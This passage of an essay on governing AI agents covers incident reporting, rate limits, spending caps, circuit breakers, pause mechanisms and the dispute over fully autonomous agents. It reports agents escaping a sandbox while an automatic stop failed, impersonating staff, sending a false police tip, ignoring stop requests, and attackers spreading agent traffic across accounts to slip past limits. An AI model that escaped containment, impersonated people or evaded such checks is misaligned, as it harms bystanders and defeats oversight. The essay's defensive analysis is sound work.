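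Stricter rules could backfire if they make companies afraid to disclose more than the law requires. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, Laseter warns that regulations that discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed. GovAI proposes piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This protection would need limits so that companies couldn't escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it first.

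All these duties fall on companies that train very large models. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, for example, New York's law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it doesn't cover a business merely for buying an ordinary AI product. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that people also need an independent way to report agents that run on downloadable models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

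New York will let the public report suspected incidents to the office that enforces its law. Scott Shambaugh could have used such a service to report the agent that attacked him over Matplotlib, but the harm was far below the law's threshold, and nobody could name the agent's operator.

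## Rate limits, spending caps and ways to stop agents

A company that must report an incident within 72 hours can keep its agents running throughout that time. Caps on what agents may do apply from the start, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

A deployer can cap three terms in the harm formula: the number of agents (N), the actions each takes per hour (r) and the hours before someone stops them (T). The deployer can also cap the loss from each harmful action, which the formula leaves out. The table applies one cap at a time to the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents, which each took 60 actions an hour for a day and together did harm 144 times.

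| Cap | What it reduces | Who can enforce it | Harmful actions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents at once | N | Deployer; developer or host, for customers they can identify | 14 |
| 30 actions an hour for each agent | r | Deployer; developer; each website, for its own pages | 72 |
| One hour without renewed approval | T | Deployer; developer | 6, if nobody renews |
| Money or permissions for each action | Loss per harmful action | Deployer; bank; the service that grants the permission | Still 144, but less costly |

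With the caps on number, speed and time combined, the fleet would take 3,000 actions instead of 1.44 million, and would probably do no harm. It would also do only 1/480 of the work, because these caps reduce useful and harmful actions in the same proportion. Caps on permissions are more selective. For example, an agent that can read a calendar but can't change it can find a free afternoon just as well as one that can do both.

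### The evidence for each cap

Companies that serve models commonly cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, mainly to share out computing power. This also limits how many agents the customer can run at once. The Hugging Face attack gives some support for a cap meant to prevent harm. Many of the roughly 1,200 agents that Redwood Research counted on the message board came from later batches, so if fewer agents had been running, fewer could have joined, though they might still have found the logins.

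A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't limit how many run in total. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker who used agents against the AI company Perplexity and other targets that autumn. In one campaign, an agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours while running at most 14 at a time. Because the attacker was also the deployer, a cap that relied on the deployer's goodwill would not have worked.

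Shavit and colleagues suggest limiting running time by having agents "time out" periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them. They don't propose an interval or report a trial. Many deployers already limit how long agents run alone, according to the survey Stein cites, but the survey doesn't show whether these limits prevent harm. If each of 1,000 agents needed a one-minute review every hour, the reviews would require seventeen people working constantly.

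OpenAI has set itself a 30-minute deadline to either dismiss a severe alert or pause the activity. The incident laws in California and New York don't limit how many agents a company may run or how fast those agents may act.

Shavit and colleagues would require a user's approval for large, irreversible payments and would bar agents from some actions, such as controlling weapons. They also suggest that an agent should assume by default that users would prefer it not to spend their money. One case suggests that limiting permissions can help. The attacker who targeted Perplexity wanted access to AI models on Amazon's cloud. At another company, the attacker's agent took over a customer's workspace and obtained temporary cloud credentials, but these didn't include permission to use the models. Help Net Security doesn't report whether anyone had restricted the credentials for that reason, so the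 company may have been lucky.

Spending caps are easy to understand, but they don't prevent harm an agent can do without spending money. A card with 240 euros on it wouldn't have stopped the agent in Lisbon from reserving six rooms, because all six were payable on arrival. The travel company needed a cap on reservations. Spending caps also add up across a fleet. If 1,000 agents can each spend 100 euros a day, their deployer can lose 100,000 euros in a day without any agent exceeding its limit.

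### How a rate limiter works

A common way for a website to limit requests is the token bucket. The tokens are just permits, and have nothing to do with the word fragments that language models process. Each account has a bucket that holds up to b tokens, and the site adds f tokens per second until the bucket is full. Every request uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, the site refuses further requests or makes them wait. The most that one account can send in t seconds, starting with a full bucket, is

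b + f × t

The burst size, b, allows for short busy spells, while the refill rate, f, sets the pace over the long run.

A booking site might choose a burst size of 10 and a refill rate of one token every five seconds (0.2 per second). A person who opens ten hotel pages at once would empty the bucket without noticing, and it would be full again 50 seconds later. An agent sending three requests a second would empty it in under four seconds, after which the site would accept only one request in fifteen. Over an hour, the agent would get at most 730 pages (10 + 0.2 × 3,600) instead of 10,800.

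An agent can wait when the person it works for is asleep. If it needs 100 hotel pages, collecting them under this limiter takes seven and a half minutes, which makes no difference to a traveller who won't read the answer until morning.

### One limit for each agent or one for the fleet

The agents that searched Epoch AI's website in October sent 36,411 requests to one address in three hours, according to Geekweek. There are 10,800 seconds in three hours, so the fleet's rate was

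36,411 ÷ 10,800 ≈ 3.4 requests per second

But there were about 40 agents. If they divided the requests evenly, each sent about 910, and the time between one agent's requests was

10,800 ÷ 910 ≈ 12 seconds

The booking site's limiter would let each account send one request every five seconds indefinitely. It would refuse no requests if each of the 40 agents had its own account, but if they all shared one limit, it would accept at most 2,170 requests in the three hours and refuse 94%. Real agents work in bursts, so separate limits would probably have stopped some requests, but far fewer than a shared limit.

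The attack on Perplexity was much faster. At its peak, the attacker's agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of 62 a second. It used more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 internet addresses over the whole attack. If the burst was spread evenly over all the addresses, each sent about 166 requests, almost exactly what the booking site's limiter would allow in 13 minutes. If the limiter counted by account instead, and the burst was spread evenly over 40 accounts, each account would send 1,200 requests and the limiter would refuse about 86% of them. Counting requests by address may therefore miss a burst that counting by account would catch.

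A site can apply one limit to a whole fleet only if it knows which accounts belong together, which depends on attribution. Agents may also try to open accounts of their own. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that one agent allegedly tried to register for a data key with the US Bureau of Economic Analysis under the name "OpenAI Research".

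A limit may also affect the wrong party. The requests that Cable and colleagues found to the US Department of Education came through a web archive. If the department had limited requests from the archive's address, it would also have shut out the archive's other users.

A quiet site can avoid the attribution problem by setting one daily edit limit for all users combined. If the operator of DSEwiki, the nearly dormant German wiki, had set a limit of 50 changes a day, the agents would have reached it in about 40 minutes at their pace in the busiest week. Editing would then have closed for ordinary visitors too, but there were hardly any. Wikipedia couldn't adopt such a rule without stopping its volunteers from editing.

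Whoever runs a fleet of agents knows which agents are its own, so it can cap their combined requests to any one outside site without having to work out who sent them. Caps at a few companies could limit much of the traffic. Akamai, which sells protection against bots, finds that four companies account for more than 90% of AI bot requests to its customers, and that OpenAI alone accounts for 42.4%. These figures include crawlers as well as agents, and omit any bot that Akamai failed to recognise. A cap at the source fails if agents reach the internet by a route their deployer isn't watching, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

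### Approval prompts and standing permission

Many users get tired of approval prompts and grant standing permission, which lets the agent carry out a class of actions without asking again. This often makes sense from the user's point of view.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful and reading each carefully takes fifteen seconds, a user will read for about 42 hours before reaching a harmful one. If users caught only 13.6% of harmful requests, as in Anthropic's test, they would read for about 300 hours for each harmful action they prevented. Hardly anyone would do this to avoid an unwanted email, and users have even less reason to do it if the harm would fall on a stranger.

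The calculation treats all requests as equally risky, but agents could ask for approval of only the riskiest ones. For the fleet of 1,000 agents, reading all 60,000 actions an hour would take 250 people, while reading only the irreversible ones, about 480 at the rate Anthropic estimated, would take two. Shavit and colleagues add that the user needs enough context to understand what an action will do. They ask, but do not answer, whether a minimum review time would stop users from approving actions without considering them.

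Something still has to recognise which actions are irreversible. According to GitLab (2026), which offers Gemini 4 Argon to its customers, Google trained the model to pause for confirmation before such actions and to admit when it can't finish a task. Six days after GitLab published this on 14 October, agents that Trajectory Labs says ran on the same model were impersonating Epoch's staff over an impossible task. Trajectory Labs had ordered them never to give up, so this wasn't a fair test of how the model behaves for ordinary customers. But the incident is a good reason to build the pause into the scaffolding, where an agent's instructions can't override it so easily.

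### Pausing agents and cancelling their access

Whoever controls an agent's scaffolding can stop the agent by ending the loop that calls the model. Asking the model to stop is less reliable, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

Automatic stops can fail too. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent continued for more than two hours, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. In two hours, the example fleet of 1,000 agents would take another 120,000 actions, about 12 of them harmful. Deployers could find such faults earlier by testing the stop on harmless agents.

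A badly timed pause can cause harm. An agent moving a traveller from one hotel to another might have cancelled the old room and not yet booked the new one. A careful deployer would have the agent book the new room before cancelling the old one, so that a pause between the two steps leaves the traveller with two rooms instead of none.

Cancelling an agent's passwords and keys can work even if nobody knows where the agent is running, because the systems it tries to use will deny it access. A deployer can also issue keys that expire after an hour, which limits T even if nobody notices a problem.

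The owner of a key has to cancel it, though, because a key still works after the visible copy is deleted. The attacker's agent took control of the customer's workspace with a key that somebody had deleted from a company's code but nobody had cancelled.

Cancelling an agent's access may also not remove what the agent has already left behind. At a second company, the attacker's agent installed a program that contacted the attacker about 1,000 times over 15 hours. Cancelling the agent's login alone might have left that program running.

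### Circuit breakers and the stock market

A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, so nobody has to decide whether to stop in the middle of a crisis. American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under today's rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. If the fall reaches 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes, and at 20% it stops for the rest of the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply near the end of the trading day.

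Trading stopped under these rules four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each halt came after the index had fallen 7%. It never reached the 13% threshold, although nobody can be sure whether it would have without the pauses. Even a short halt may help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic system paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

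China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market passed both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them. The thresholds were also so close together that the market had little room to recover after the pause.

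A deployer could build something similar for its own agents if it can measure their failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with independent failures, a breaker that stops the whole fleet at the sixth failure in a day would stop it unnecessarily about once in five years. If a shared fault made all 1,000 fail, the breaker would trip after the first six. This limits correlated failure with few unnecessary stops, as long as the failures don't all happen at the same instant.

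Counting failures can also reveal agents that are too slow to trip a rate limit. During the attack on Perplexity, Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed attempts to find private files over 14 hours, an average of only about four a minute. At a steady pace, a breaker set to trip at 50 failures in an hour would have tripped after about 11 minutes.

The comparison with markets fails on the open internet because no single party can halt every agent. A stock exchange can halt all trading because every trade passes through it, but a deployer can stop only its own agents, and a website only the agents that visit it. Vandals could also trigger a breaker on purpose. If six failures stop a company's whole fleet, a rival could cause six failures. The deployer could reduce this risk by stopping only work on the affected task or website, but the narrower halt might miss a fault that was spreading.

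### Actions that nobody can undo

Shavit and colleagues recommend that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions they approve beforehand. One way to make an action reversible is to delay it. An email program might hold each message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. But the delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake, and AISI took up to three days to notice what its agents had done.

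Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on what other people have done since. Backups can restore deleted files, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment if the recipient hasn't withdrawn the money, but nobody can make people forget a secret or an accusation they have read.

On 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press. The website's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Deleting the tip at that point would have undone nearly all the harm, but it would have undone very little if a detective had already read it and questioned an innocent person. Anthropic disclosed the incident 83 days after the agent sent the tip, far too late for a correction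 to prevent such questioning.

The agent needed only a browser that could submit a form to do this. A deployer could have let it read pages and fill in forms but blocked the final submission. That access would probably have been enough for generating examples.

### The cost of limits and who bears it

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that websites already restrict agents too freely. They think a person who is entitled to use a site should normally be able to send an agent instead. The site should restrict the agent only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means that works. A dating site or an online support group might have good reason to keep agents out altogether, but a shop that merely wants customers to use its own agent wouldn't.

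They accept that heavy traffic is a concrete harm. Platforms have told them that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. They also cite a report that OpenAI's bot overwhelmed the website of a seven-person company. OpenAI also treats service interruptions as harm to outsiders. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, quotes its criteria for notifying affected organisations, which include cases where its models "may have impaired the availability of an online service".

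A rate limit usually satisfies Pattison and colleagues' test better than a complete block, since a slow agent can still finish its work. But a limit designed around human habits may be too strict for an honest agent that reads a hundred pages for one customer, and a small site may be unable to afford a higher one. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could pay small fees for the pages they use. That would help cover the site's running costs, but it wouldn't give volunteer moderators more time.

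American courts have found it hard to say how much traffic is too much. In 2000, a court barred a company's automated program from eBay, where it accounted for about 1.5% of daily traffic. In a later case over mass emails to Intel's employees, California's Supreme Court required proof that the computers had been damaged or impaired. An early ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity suggests that agents would need permission from both the user and the site, which would give sites wide power to refuse them.

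Sites may misuse their power to limit agents. An online shop could slow down a competitor's agent and claim to be protecting its servers. Pattison and colleagues would require sites to disclose how they treat agents, so that users can complain or go elsewhere. They would also require agents to identify themselves, but on pages that anyone can read anonymously, an agent could show that it is authorised without naming its user.

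Blanket restrictions can also block the wrong traffic. Pattison and colleagues cite Cloudflare's estimate that, at one point in 2025, programs collecting training data produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users. A site that blocks both to reduce its load will shut out many customers' agents for little additional benefit.

Shavit and colleagues point out that checking an agent with a second copy of the same model can double a deployer's computing bill, so companies may cut back on monitoring to offer lower prices. Competition also discourages caps, because a company whose agents stop every hour for approval will look slow beside one whose agents carry on. Customers pay for persistence, and GitLab advertises that Argon completed 93.8% of the benchmark runs in which it hit a tool error or a time-out. Rules that applied to every deployer would remove most of the disadvantage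 of using monitoring and caps, at least among companies that obey them.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would go much further than capping agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that the risk to people increases as users hand over more control.

They describe five levels of control. At the lowest level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, it chooses between paths a programmer has written, then which tool to use, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They call a system fully autonomous if it can do this beyond constraints people set in advance. They say only that level should be off limits, because a system free to create and run any code could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous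 systems, in which people keep some control.

Part of the argument is that errors build on one another. A mistaken fact can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, which produces a misleading result that later steps depend on. Harms can spread in the same way. A stranger who hijacks an agent and makes it send out confidential information can use that information to damage the user's finances and find more victims. People who trust the agent too much will be slow to notice these problems.

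The incidents of 2026 support the worry about code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and those at AISI and Trajectory Labs could all write and run programs. In each case they went beyond limits that people had set or assumed were in place.

The definition is hard to apply, though. Programming agents write and run code, and whether they count as fully autonomous depends on what counts as a constraint. If a sandbox counts, OpenAI's agents weren't fully autonomous until they escaped from it, when it was too late for a ban on building them to help. If it doesn't, the ban covers products that many people use at work.

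A ban would also be hard to enforce. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the highest level with two commands, one to create the code and one to run it. Anybody with a downloaded model could write something similar. And agents at lower levels can do plenty of harm. The agent in Lisbon needed only a browser, and Meta's agent only had to post on a forum.

Pattison and colleagues reply that the agents they defend would have limits. The agents would act within the authority a user had given them, carry credentials that a site could check, and owe the user duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. They also say that, given the progress and investment so far, the question is now whether platforms should let agents in, not whether to build them. That is a weak answer to Mitchell and colleagues, since heavy investment in a technology doesn't make it safe.

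Pattison and colleagues describe a contest in which sites block agents, developers disguise them, and sites respond with stricter blocks. Disguised agents are the hardest to trace, limit or stop. If a site admits agents that identify themselves, their operators have a reason to be honest, and the site can set one limit for each operator and cancel that operator's access after an incident. For operators who want to be let in, delegated and authenticated access is therefore probably safer than a ban. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill that Pattison and colleagues consider very close to their own proposals.

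The two positions are partly compatible, since a government could forbid agents that run code without constraints and still protect a traveller's right to send an identified agent to a booking site. It is still disputed whether any constraint will hold against an agent that can write its own tools. In 2026, constraints in the agents' own environments failed repeatedly, while checks by the systems they were trying to enter had mixed results. Perplexity's checks blocked every attempt for two weeks, but the same attacker's agent got into two other companies. The volunteers who run a small wiki may have no way to check credentials.
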